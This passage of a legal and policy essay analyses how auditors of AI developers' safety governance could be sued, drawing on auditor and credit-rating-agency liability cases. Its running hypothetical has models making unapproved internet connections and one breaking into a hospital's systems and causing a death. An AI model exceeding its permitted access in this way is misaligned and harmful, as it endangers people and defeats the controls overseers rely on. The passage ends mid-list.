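Cardozo's worry applies even more to safety opinions. A financial auditor can at least see how much a client has borrowed, but an auditor of safety governance would find it much harder to estimate how many businesses might rely on a developer's models, or how much they might lose.

Under this rule the bank would lose a claim for negligence. It could still sue for fraud, and *Ultramares* gave fraud a fairly wide meaning. An auditor commits fraud if its work was so poor that it had no genuine belief in its own opinion. It may also be liable for deceit if it makes a false statement as a fact within its own knowledge, even if it believed the statement. The court sent the fraud claim back for a new trial partly because Touche, Niven had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed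 with the books.

An auditor therefore has good reason to choose its words carefully. Writing "Every connection had prior approval" is riskier than writing "in our opinion, the developer complied in all material respects", especially if the auditor looked at only 59 of 6,000 connections.

### Lenders the auditor has dealt with

New York's courts do let some outsiders sue. In an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and send the buyer a copy. The certificate was wrong, and the buyer overpaid. The weighers had to compensate the buyer because the whole purpose of their job was to inform that buyer.

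The New York Court of Appeals' *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (1985) turned these precedents into a test that lawyers call near-privity, meaning a relationship almost as close as a contract. An outsider must show three things:

- The accountants knew that someone would use their report for a particular purpose.
- They knew which party or parties would rely on it for that purpose.
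- They did something that linked them to that party and showed that they understood its reliance.

The court applied the test to two lenders' claims on the same day. It dismissed the claim of Credit Alliance, which had lent millions to a company after reading accounts audited by Arthur Andersen. Credit Alliance alleged that Andersen knew or should have known that the lender was seeing the accounts, but not that the company had hired Andersen in order to show the lender the accounts, or that Andersen had ever dealt with the lender. The court allowed European American Bank's claim to proceed because the borrower's auditors knew that the bank was the main lender and had met with it repeatedly to discuss the borrower's inventory and unpaid invoices.

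The bank that lent to the AI developer would therefore need to have dealt with the auditor. Meetings in which the auditor explained its safety opinion to the bank's loan officers might well be enough, but an unsolicited phone call would not be. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Security Pacific Business Credit Inc v Peat Marwick Main and Co* (1992), where the lender claimed to have lost at least $8 million, the dissenting judge called the resulting obstacle one of the most forbidding in the country. The court set out the same three requirements in *Sykes v RFD Third Ave. 1 Assoc., LLC* (2010).

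Paying an auditor does not by itself give someone the right to sue it for negligence in New York. In *Carter v Carlis*, a New York court rejected a negligence claim by plaintiffs who had paid some of the auditor's fees directly but had never communicated with it. Some people propose that insurers and banks pay into a pool to fund evaluators of AI developers. They would not gain a right to sue those evaluators in New York merely by contributing.

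An unfortunate side effect of the third requirement is that an auditor can reduce its risk of liability by refusing to speak to the people who use its report. Those people may badly need to know what a safety opinion doesn't cover, and a conversation is often the easiest way to explain it.

### Loans the auditor knows about

Most American states take a middle position, based on Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. An auditor who carelessly gives false information is liable to a limited group of people if the auditor meant the information to guide them, or knew that its client did. Those people must also have relied on the information in the transaction the auditor had in mind, or in a substantially similar one.

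The Institute illustrates the rule with bank loans. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit to get a $50,000 loan, the lender can sue even if the client named no bank, or named one and borrowed from another. If the auditor agreed that the report would go to one named bank only, other lenders can't sue. An auditor who knows only that companies generally show audited accounts to banks isn't liable to a bank that relies on them.

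Under Section 552, the bank in the example could sue if the developer had told the auditor that the opinion was for a $200 million loan, even if the auditor had never heard of the bank. If the bank had lent $2 billion instead, it probably could not sue, because the auditor isn't liable when a change in the transaction materially increases the risk.

The California Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. The case concerned Osborne Computer, which sold the first portable personal computer for the mass market. By late 1982 its sales were $10 million a month, and it planned to go public. Arthur Young gave it a clean opinion on accounts showing a profit of $69,000, and delivered 100 printed copies of the opinion. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. The investors' expert thought the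 company had lost more than $3 million in the period those accounts covered. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded debts and wanted to warn the board about weak internal controls, but his superiors did not send the warning.

A jury found that Arthur Young was negligent but had not committed fraud or negligent misrepresentation, and it awarded the investors about $4.3 million. The California Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that only the client can sue over a negligent audit, but that the people Section 552 covers can sue if the auditor's report contains a negligent misstatement.

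The court gave three reasons, which apply unevenly to AI. The first was that the client prepares the accounts, supplies most of the information and decides who receives the report, while the auditor is often the only solvent defendant when the client fails. The auditor could easily pay for most of a loss that it did little to cause. A safety auditor would depend on the developer at least as much, since the developer controls its models, logs and staff. People would also disagree more about what a competent safety auditor should have noticed, because the criteria are newer.

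The court's second reason was that lenders and investors can protect themselves by investigating the client, demanding better terms, or hiring their own auditor. The bank in the example could have asked the auditor for a letter accepting responsibility to it. A small business that uses the developer's model to answer emails couldn't realistically do any of this, so the argument is weaker for many of the people a safety opinion is meant to reassure.

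The court's last reason concerned incentives. It had seen no data proving that wider liability makes audits more careful, and it thought auditors might respond by avoiding young industries, where many companies fail and investors sue whether or not the audit was careful. AI development is such an industry. The court's prediction was a plausible guess, since it had no data on that either.

Justice Joyce Kennard dissented in the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, stressing that the company gave the printed reports to potential investors and that a reasonably careful audit would have found the errors. Her position had some support in other states. New Jersey's highest court had ruled in 1983 that auditors owe a duty to anyone they should foresee will receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. It expected that auditors would then work more carefully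 and insure against the extra claims. Wisconsin's highest court added that credit becomes more expensive if lenders must absorb the cost of bad audits or pay for their own audits. These are reasonable arguments, but few courts have followed them, and New Jersey's legislature restricted the rule in 1995. *Economic Harm* counted only two jurisdictions that used this foreseeability test.

A public authority may have a stronger claim against an auditor than an ordinary reader of the audit report has. In the California Court of Appeal's *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), an auditor argued that it owed no duty to the interests that the state's insurance commissioner represented. The trial judge and the appeal court both let the commissioner's claim continue. An auditor who knows that a regulator will use its report can't easily treat the regulator as an unrelated third party.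 A safety auditor should expect the same if a law requires the developer to file the auditor's opinion with an agency.

### What the opinion is for

An audit's purpose is particularly important in English law. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman*, which the House of Lords decided in 1990, the claimant had taken over Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment. Fidelity's share price had fallen from 143p to 63p after poor results, and Caparo paid up to 125p a share. The audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million. According to the House of Lords, Caparo alleged that they should have shown a loss of over £400,000, and that it would not have bid at that price if it had known.

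The judges assumed that the allegations were true and still ruled for the auditor. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could supervise the company together at its general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The auditor therefore owed Caparo no duty as an investor, or even as a shareholder buying more shares.

Lord Bridge distinguished a report in general circulation from one whose author knows it will reach a particular person, or a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction. A report meant to give customers and the public confidence, as the Accord intends, looks much more like the first kind. A law requiring safety audits could change this by stating whom the audits are meant to protect.

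The table applies the four approaches to the bank, assuming that the auditor was careless but honest and did not disclaim responsibility.

| Rule | The auditor knew of no loan | The auditor knew of the $200 million loan but not the bank | The auditor knew the bank and discussed the opinion with it for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | No claim | No claim | Claim |
| Section 552 (California and many other states) | No claim | Claim | Claim |
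| *Caparo* (England) | No claim | Probably a claim | Claim |
| Foreseeability (New Jersey's rule in 1983) | Claim, if the developer supplied the opinion for the loan | Claim | Claim |

So an auditor can control much of this exposure by asking why the developer wants the opinion and limiting who may use it. Naming the intended users, as accountants do, helps, but it can also strengthen those users' claims against the auditor. An opinion "for the use of the three banks financing the new data centre" would give those banks a better claim than one "for the board".

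None of these rules protects an auditor from its own client. When a company fails, whoever takes over its affairs can sue the auditor in the company's name. After Colonial Bank collapsed in 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, acting as the bank's receiver, sued the bank's auditor, PwC. A judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million in 2018, and the parties settled for $335 million the next year. The AI developer's bankruptcy trustee could argue that a careful auditor would have exposed the unapproved connections in time to stop them. The auditor would reply that the managers already knew. In New York, that defense often defeats the claim when the managers committed fraud on the company's behalf.

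### Suits by investors

Investors in a listed developer could also sue the auditor under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal ban on securities fraud. They would have to show that the auditor's false statement was important to investors and caused their loss. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), a case against an accounting firm, that plaintiffs must prove an intent to deceive, not just carelessness. Federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger of misleading investors that was so obvious the auditor must have known about it.

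An auditor who never tested whether anyone could bypass the software block on internet connections might only have been negligent. One who found twenty unapproved connections, accepted an absurd explanation and signed the report would be much more likely to be liable. Section 11, which covers reports in registration statements, is stricter because the auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably.

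The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994) that investors cannot sue people who merely help someone else commit fraud. The SEC can still bring such cases. The ruling does little to protect an auditor who signs a false opinion, because the opinion is the auditor's own statement. It would better protect an evaluator who privately advised a developer that later misled investors about its safety.

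The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits harder to bring and less dangerous to lose. Investors must now state facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the auditor's documents. An auditor who did not knowingly break the law generally pays only its own share of the damages. Suppose investors lost $1 billion and a jury found the auditor 10% responsible. Before 1995, the auditor might have had to pay the whole $1 billion if the company was bankrupt. Now it owes $100 million, plus up to $50 million more if the other defendants can't pay. It may owe somewhat more to investors of modest means who lost a large part of their savings. An auditor who knowingly took part in the fraud can still have to pay everything.

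*The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) tracked shareholder suits against auditors since the Act. The number of suits fell, and courts dismissed more of them. A merely careless safety auditor therefore faces a smaller risk from investors than the size of the investors' losses suggests. Defending against a weak suit can still cost millions, and an auditor can't be sure that a jury will distinguish a bad mistake from a reckless one.

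### Contracts, indemnities and the German cap

An auditor can try to limit its liability by contract, and the developer might agree not to claim more than ten times the fee. But that agreement wouldn't bind the bank, which never signed it. The auditor could also put a disclaimer in its report. In *Hedley Byrne* (1964), a disclaimer protected a bank from liability for a favourable credit reference. But in a later case about surveyors who valued ordinary people's homes, the House of Lords struck out the disclaimers under a law against unfair contract terms. A court would probably be more willing to let an auditor disclaim responsibility to a bank than to a family.

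Alternatively, the developer could promise to pay any damages the auditor owes to others (an indemnity). The SEC does not allow this for the auditors of public companies' accounts. If a client has agreed to cover the auditor's liability for its own negligence, the SEC no longer considers the auditor independent, because the auditor has less reason to be careful and objective. SEC staff take the same view of indemnities for losses caused by managers' deliberate lies. The AICPA's ethics rules are less strict about this second kind of indemnity for private companies.

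An accounting firm that audits Alphabet's or Meta's accounts would put that work at risk if it accepted an indemnity for auditing the same company's safety governance. An evaluator that does no financial auditing could accept one because this rule doesn't apply to it. However, the auditor most needs an indemnity when the developer has caused an enormous loss, when the developer is least likely to be able to pay. An indemnity from a parent company as rich as Alphabet is therefore worth far more than one from a developer that depends on raising new money.

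Germany limits auditors' liability by statute. For many years the maximum was €4 million for an audit of a listed company and €1 million for most others, unless the auditor acted intentionally. In June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's main share index, admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. EY had given Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for years. A 2021 law raised the limit to €16 million for companies with securities on a regulated market, €4 million for other banks and insurers, and €1.5 million for everyone else. It also removed the limit for the first group if the auditor was grossly negligent.

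Even the new €16 million cap is less than 1% of the money missing at Wirecard. German auditors of listed companies now have a strong reason to avoid gross negligence, but a much weaker financial reason to take more care than avoiding it requires. The same approach would be harder to apply to AI safety. Lawyers know fairly well what a grossly negligent check of a bank balance looks like, but nobody has decided which tests of a model's restrictions are so basic that skipping them would be grossly negligent.

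### Whether to accept a client

An auditor deciding whether to take on a developer has to weigh the fee against the cost of the work and the damages it might have to pay. In its simplest form, it accepts if

*fee ≥ cost of work + (probability of being held liable × loss borne)*

An auditor held liable pays the smallest of the damages, any cap on them, and the amount its assets and insurance can cover. In a hypothetical example, the fee is $20 million, the work costs $12 million, and the auditor has a 0.5% chance of being held liable for a $5 billion loss.

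| Auditor | Loss borne | Expected damages | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, no cap | $5 billion | $25 million | $37 million | Refuses |
| Large firm, $500 million cap | $500 million | $2.5 million | $14.5 million | Accepts |
| Firm with only $50 million, no cap | $50 million | $0.25 million | $12.25 million | Accepts |

The $20 million fee leaves $8 million to cover expected damages, so an auditor with a 0.5% chance of being held liable would accept the client if it had to pay no more than $1.6 billion in damages. A cap also protects an auditor that has underestimated its chance of liability. Under the $500 million cap, the auditor would break even at a probability of 1.6%, whereas if it had to pay the full $5 billion, it could accept only if the probability were 0.16% or less. Nobody has insured or litigated enough safety opinions to know the true probability,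 so a sensible auditor would want a wide margin for error.

The small firm accepts the client because it is judgment-proof against most of the loss. It couldn't pay a $50 million claim, so a $5 billion one is no worse for it. A developer that wanted a cheap opinion could hire such a firm, and people who trusted the opinion could recover almost nothing from it.

The formula leaves out the auditor's reputation. A firm that approved a developer's controls just before a disaster could lose other clients whatever the courts decided, and a liability cap wouldn't prevent that. The formula also assumes that auditors weigh a small chance of ruin only by its expected cost. Partners who remember Arthur Andersen's collapse might refuse a job that threatened the whole firm, even if the expected profit was good.

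### More willing and less careful

Suppose the auditor could cut its chance of being held liable from 0.5% to 0.3% by spending another $3 million on attacking the developer's controls and checking logs that the staff hadn't selected. This would reduce its expected damages by 0.2% of the amount it would pay if held liable, so the extra work would pay for itself only if that amount were more than $1.5 billion.

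The work would cost $3 million. On average, it would save the auditor under the $500 million cap $1 million and the firm with $50 million $100,000. Neither would do it unless a regulator or the client required it, or they did it out of professional pride. If the work also cut the chance of the $5 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it would save society $10 million on average.

The auditor that bears the full $5 billion would do the extra work if it took the job. But it would spend $15 million on the audit, including the extra work, and expect to pay another $15 million in damages, so it refuses the job at a $20 million fee. In this example, an auditor accepts the job and does the extra work only if it bears between $1.5 billion and about $1.67 billion. Below that range it accepts but does the cheaper audit, and above it the developer has no auditor.

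No legislature could find such a narrow range in practice, but changing the fee or the legal standard can widen it. If the developer paid slightly more than $30 million, a trivial sum for a company worth a trillion dollars, even the fully liable auditor would expect a small profit. It would be hard to find a firm that could pay $5 billion, or an insurer willing to cover it.

A clear legal standard would help more than a cap. The California Supreme Court quoted an economist's point that liability encourages care only if careful auditors are less likely to be held liable than careless ones. Suppose courts could recognise the extra $3 million of work as good enough and never held an auditor who did it liable. Even without a cap, the auditor would then accept the $20 million fee, spend $15 million and face no damages. With only the $500 million cap, the auditor would also accept the client but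 would skip the extra work, which would cost $3 million and save only $2.5 million.

Above all, AI safety lacks a clear standard. Two experts could honestly disagree in court about whether the auditor should have tried a particular attack. A standard also goes out of date as the technology changes, and an auditor that is protected from lawsuits as long as it follows the standard may not look for dangers the standard leaves out.

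### How well this fits the research

In *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (1993), Dye models auditors who choose how carefully to work and can't pay more than they own. In the model, richer auditors do better audits because they have more to lose, and clients pay partly for a claim on the auditor's wealth if something goes wrong. Dye also shows that tougher auditing standards can lower audit quality, because some auditors may find the standards so costly that they stop complying and accept the legal risk.

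In Laux and Newman's model (*Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, 2010), auditors refuse risky clients most often when liability is either very light or very strict, and least often in between. The formula, by contrast, implies that auditors refuse more clients as liability grows. A likely reason for the difference is that the fee isn't fixed. Investors who can recover money from a careless auditor will pay more for the client's shares, so the client can afford a higher fee. If liability is very strict, legal costs cancel out this benefit. A modest amount of liability might therefore make auditors more willing to accept AI developers as clients, provided the people relying on the opinion were willing to pay for the protection.

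Studies of real auditors suggest that they avoid legal risk. Krishnan and Krishnan (1997), in *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations*, compared auditors who resigned with auditors whose clients dismissed them, and found that the clients of those who resigned were more likely to attract lawsuits. Shu's *Auditor Resignations* (2000) used past suits against auditors to estimate the legal risk each client posed to its auditor. Auditors were more likely to resign when that risk rose or when a client no longer suited the audit firm's usual business. Neither study can fully separate fear of lawsuits from other reasons to leave a troubled company, such as unpaid fees or managers who lie.

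Experiments avoid this problem, but the decisions in them have no real consequences. In *Client-Acceptance Decisions* (2000), Johnstone gave audit partners descriptions of a possible client and varied the client's risks. The partners tended to turn risky clients away rather than charge them more or plan extra work. If safety auditors did the same, a risky developer might not be able to get an auditor by offering a higher fee.

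There is also some evidence that auditors become less cautious when the law protects them more. Auditors are supposed to warn investors if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) looked at companies that later went bankrupt, where a warning would have been right in hindsight. It found that auditors were less likely to have given one after the 1995 Act than before it. But the economy was booming in the late 1990s, which may have made auditors more optimistic regardless of the law.

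Comparing American states helps with that objection, because auditors in different states face the same national economy. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn about financially distressed companies in states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily. This fits the idea that liability affects auditors' behaviour, but the extra warnings may not all have come from better audits, since an auditor who fears a lawsuit may also warn about companies that are likely to survive.

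Lennox and Li (2012) found a different result in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*. They studied British accounting firms that became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' homes and savings from most claims over their colleagues' mistakes. They found no evidence that audit quality fell. The firms still had their own capital and reputations to lose, which may have kept them careful. A new evaluator with $50 million and a single large client would have less capital and less of a reputation to lose.

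## Credit rating agencies that refused expert liability in 2010

In July 2010 Congress exposed credit rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings that companies quoted in American prospectuses. The largest agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings, and Ford's finance company had to withdraw a bond sale. This is a clear case of assurance providers withdrawing when their liability rose, although the regulator relented so quickly that nobody learned how long the agencies would have kept refusing.

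### Expert liability under Section 11

A company that sells securities to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. The section, titled *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code, allows suits against the company, its directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) and certain experts.

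An expert is an accountant, an engineer, an appraiser or anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". Experts are liable only for their own reports, and only if they agreed to be named by the company. Rule 436 (eCFR, *Consents required in special cases*) therefore requires a company to file an expert's written consent whenever it quotes or summarises the expert's report. This protects experts from becoming liable for a prospectus they have never seen, and lets them stop the company from quoting them.

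To avoid liability, the expert has to prove that it investigated reasonably and that it believed its report, on reasonable grounds, when the registration statement took effect. This is called the due diligence defence, and the company can't use it. A buyer usually doesn't have to prove that the expert was careless, or even that the buyer read the report.

Damages depend on how far the price has fallen and can't exceed the offering price. Suppose the developer in the earlier example sells $50 billion of shares with a clean opinion on its internet-access rule in the prospectus, and the shares lose 40% when the unapproved connections come to light. Damages could reach $20 billion, minus any part of the fall the defendants can attribute to other causes. Unlike in federal fraud suits, an auditor that did not knowingly break the law may owe the whole amount if the other defendants can't pay.

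The Supreme Court made opinions somewhat safer to give in *Omnicare* (2015), five years after the rating agencies refused liability. It held that a sincere opinion isn't false under Section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. An auditor who honestly concluded that the controls worked would have a good defence, unless the report omitted the fact that the developer had chosen which logs to show.

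### Ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies also rate asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as mortgages or car loans. The bank that assembles the pool usually divides the bonds into layers, and the lowest layer takes the first losses. The top layer can therefore earn AAA, the highest rating, even if many of the loans are mediocre.

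From 1982, Rule 436(g) exempted ratings from SEC-recognised agencies from Section 11. Companies could print these ratings without the agencies' consent, and the agencies weren't liable as experts. Other suits against the agencies were also difficult, because courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech.

Since the early 1970s, the agencies had also charged the companies whose bonds they rated instead of the investors who used the ratings. A bank with mortgage securities to sell could ask several agencies for a preliminary view, then hire those that allowed the biggest AAA layer, so stricter agencies lost the fee.

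The switch from charging investors to charging issuers provides some evidence on how much this mattered. Moody's made the switch a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P). *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and the gap closed once S&P also charged issuers. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain, on bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, though this doesn't prove that the new ratings were less accurate.

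The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Americans for Financial Reform (2022), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, quoted to the SEC a description of the agencies as "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction".

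Bad incentives were only part of the cause. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and many investors with their own money at stake made the same mistake. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. But a handful of banks brought the agencies most of their mortgage deals, so an agency stood to lose more business by displeasing one of them than by displeasing an ordinary corporate borrower.

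In 2015 S&P settled with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion over its ratings of mortgage securities and similar products. Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in 2017. These suits relied on laws other than expert liability, and the settlements were a small fraction of what investors had lost.

In 2009 the SEC considered repealing the exemption because it saw no good reason to keep protecting recognised agencies from a liability that unrecognised ones already faced.

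### From the repeal to the SEC's letters

President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crash, on 21 July 2010. Section 939G of the act nullified Rule 436(g) from the next day. Cleary Gottlieb's *Ratings Disclosures in Registered Offerings* (2010), published on the day of the signing, warned the law firm's clients that the main agencies would not give consent.

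Most corporate borrowers could manage without the rating agencies' consent. SEC staff let them mention a rating for limited purposes, such as explaining their cost of funds, according to the National Law Review. But sellers of asset-backed securities needed consent, which no major agency would give. Their sales usually depended on a minimum rating, and the SEC's rules required the prospectus to disclose any such condition.

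S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. According to the Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, Ford Motor Credit and another issuer pulled their sales on 21 July.

The SEC's staff responded one day later, on 22 July. *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010), by the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, announced a no-action letter. In it, the staff promised for six months not to recommend enforcement against issuers that left ratings out of the prospectus.

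Ford's sale then went ahead. Ford Credit's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2010), a sales document outside the registration statement, was filed on 27 July and listed the ratings the company expected for about $980 million of notes. On the same day, the SEC's staff confirmed, in answers that PwC reproduces, that a rating in such a document needs no consent. Buyers therefore had the same information as before the repeal, and still had no Section 11 claim against the agencies.

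The relief was due to end on 24 January 2011. The SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010), dated 23 November, extended it "pending further notice". The staff understood that the agencies were still refusing to accept expert liability, and that without the extension nobody could sell asset-backed securities through a registered offering.

Congress's repeal of the rating agencies' exemption remains law. The eCFR still printed the exemption, Rule 436(g), in June 2026, but it has no effect. Under the no-action relief, the SEC's staff stopped enforcing the disclosure requirement that would have made the repeal matter most. That relief still stood in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform and others asked the SEC to reverse it, and the SEC does not appear to have done so since.

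### Whether the agencies would have given in

Americans for Financial Reform argues that the letter contradicts both the wording of Dodd-Frank and what Congress intended. Massachusetts had also written to the SEC about its letters to Ford, and welcomed the new law for imposing "a duty of competence" on the agencies.

The critics have a point about bargaining, because the agencies lost almost nothing by refusing once the SEC dropped the disclosure requirement. If the SEC had waited a few months, the agencies might have consented for a higher fee, or at least for the safest deals. A smaller agency might have consented to win business from the larger ones.

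But the agencies also had good reason to refuse. If an agency charged Ford a hypothetical 0.05% of the notes' value, it would earn $490,000 but could in theory owe investors the full $980 million. One such payout in every 2,000 deals of this size would use up the fees from all of them. The agency would also have to defend a prediction about several years of loan repayments, made with its own methods, to a jury that knew how the prediction had turned out.

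Issuers could also sell securities privately to large institutions under the SEC's Rule 144A, without a registration statement and so without Section 11 liability. The SEC (2025) reports that banks and other private issuers have made no registered sales of securities backed by home mortgages since June 2013, and that nearly all their sales since then have been under Rule 144A. Expert liability probably didn't cause this, because the public market for securities backed by car loans and credit cards stayed active under the same relief. Market participants often blame a rule that requires up to 270 items of data on each mortgage. Still, the episode shows that when public sale becomes too burdensome, deals can continue in private, where Section 11 doesn't protect buyers.

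It is also unclear whether liability would have made the ratings better. Dodd-Frank increased the agencies' legal exposure in other ways, such as by making private fraud suits against them easier to plead. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate bond ratings were lower after the Act, with more false warnings and less informative downgrades. The agencies seem to have become more cautious without becoming more accurate, although the economy also changed a lot in those years.

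Accounting firms, by contrast, have consented to Section 11 liability for decades. Companies must include audited accounts in a registration statement, so they will pay enough to get the auditor's consent. Accounts mostly describe the past, and an auditor can defend its work by showing that it followed detailed standards. A safety opinion on whether staff obeyed the internet-access rule last year would also describe the past, but its auditor would have no comparable standards. For now, safety auditors would probably act more like the rating agencies and refuse consent.

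### Narrower exemptions

The SEC has exempted other reports from expert liability, with tighter limits than it placed on ratings.

| Report | Limit on the exemption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | The agency had to be one that the SEC recognised | Void since July 2010 |
| Accountant's review of interim accounts | The report must state that it is much narrower than an audit and gives no opinion | In force |
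| Mining expert's report | Covers only certain matters, such as legal questions, on which the expert relied on the company | In force |
| Limited assurance on greenhouse gas emissions | Did not extend to reasonable assurance | Never took effect |

In an interim review, an accountant checks a company's quarterly figures, mainly by asking questions and making comparisons. These reviews are exempt from expert liability. Without the exemption, accountants would want to do something close to an audit every quarter. Investors lose fairly little protection because the same firm normally audits the full year and accepts liability for that opinion if it appears in a registration statement. The SEC has required listed companies to get interim reviews since 2000, and this requirement would have been harder to impose if accountants had been unwilling to do them.

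The SEC's climate rule of March 2024 copied this approach. It required larger listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these were important to investors, and eventually to get an outside attestation of the figures. Some commenters had warned that expert liability would deter attestation providers, so the SEC exempted attestations that gave only limited assurance. From their 2033 financial year, the largest companies would have needed reasonable rather than limited assurance, which the exemption did not cover.

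That timetable will probably never apply. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while companies and states challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025. On 29 May 2026 it proposed to rescind the rule, which would remove the provisions on attestation and expert consent (Haddad, Nikonov and Strumolo, 2026, *Why SEC Climate Rule Rescission Wouldn't End Disclosure*). The proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). The SEC was still reviewing them on 31 August and does not appear to have adopted a final rule since.

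Both exemptions covered work that was openly less thorough than an audit, and both were meant to be followed by fuller assurance with fuller liability. The ratings exemption had neither feature. An AAA rating conveyed as much confidence as an opinion can, and no liable expert checked it later. An exemption for limited assurance on safety governance would follow the better pattern of the first two exemptions if it had an end date. Without one, developers and auditors would have a strong reason never to move to reasonable assurance.

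The mining exemption would also be useful in audits of AI developers. An auditor who relied on a company's own list of models could accept liability for testing the approvals, but not for the completeness of the list. The auditor would have to state this limit very clearly in the report, because a model missing from the list may be the most dangerous one.

### A safety attestation in a prospectus

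Suppose the developer with the internet-access rule is about to sell shares, and its auditor has concluded that the rule worked all year. The developer may need the auditor's consent to mention that conclusion, depending on where and how it does so.

| What the developer publishes | Consent needed? |
|---|---|
| A prospectus that quotes or summarises the auditor's conclusion | Yes |
| An annual report that quotes it, if a later registration statement incorporates that report | Yes |
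| A prospectus in which managers call the controls effective and add that they considered an outside review | Probably not |
| A prospectus that mentions only that the company has hired an auditor | Probably not |
| A free writing prospectus that quotes the conclusion | No |

SEC staff generally look at whether a company attributes a statement to an expert or makes it as its own. A developer that stated its auditor's conclusions as its own could therefore get some of the benefit of an outside review without exposing the auditor to liability under Section 11.

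An evaluator that isn't an accounting firm might argue that its profession gives its statements no special authority. Courts have had little reason to consider this argument for people who test AI models. It would be awkward for an evaluator that had just consented to the developer naming it as an expert.

Consent can also mean more work for the auditor. According to the PCAOB, when a company reuses audited accounts in a new registration statement, the accountant has to give a newly dated consent and should check what has happened since the audit. A safety auditor asked in September to consent to the use of an opinion on the previous year would want to make the same check, because the developer might since have trained several new models and replaced the software that blocks their connections.

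If the auditor refuses, the developer can leave the report out. Investors then have no Section 11 claim against the auditor, though they could still sue it for fraud. The developer remains liable for what it says about its own controls. If it praised them without mentioning an adverse report it held, investors could argue that the omission made the praise misleading.

The directors and underwriters would also lose some protection. To avoid liability for errors in an expert's part of the prospectus, they need only show that they neither believed nor had reasonable grounds to believe it was wrong. For claims the company makes on its own authority, they must show that they made a reasonable investigation. Few bankers could investigate whether a model can get around its network restrictions, so they might press the developer to pay what the auditor wanted for its consent.

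A regulator could instead keep the report in the prospectus and waive the consent requirement. The SEC did this for companies that Arthur Andersen had audited, under a rule in CustomsMobile's *Written consents*. Investors could still read Andersen's opinions, but they couldn't sue the firm under Section 11 over opinions it hadn't agreed to include.

An auditor's refusal wouldn't stop an AI developer from selling shares, because no SEC rule requires the developer to include a safety attestation in its registration statement. Ford couldn't sell its bonds when the rating agencies refused because its filing had to include ratings. If Congress or the SEC adopted a similar rule for safety attestations while auditors still refused to consent, it would recreate the deadlock of July 2010. A law requiring developers to publish the report outside the registration statement would avoid the deadlock but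 leave the auditor free of expert liability.

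## Certifiers sued after injuries, oil spills and data breaches

Claims against accountants and rating agencies are nearly always over financial losses. People have also sued the certifiers of fire extinguishers, breast implants, ships and computer security, in some cases over injuries. The rules that protect an auditor against claims by lenders unknown to it give it much less protection against claims by injured strangers.

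Suppose an auditor carelessly reports that the developer's internet-access rule works. A month later, a model that nobody had approved for internet access breaks into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies when equipment stops working. The family might have a claim against the auditor, even though the patient had never heard of it.

### Two rules for physical harm

Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it. This covers harm to the person who acted and to any third person whom the giver of the information should have expected to be in danger. The patient's family could use this rule if the hospital had connected its equipment to the developer's systems because of the auditor's report.

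Section 324A covers careless services. It applies if the auditor should have recognised that its work for the developer was necessary to protect other people. The family must also show at least one of three things:

- The auditor's carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
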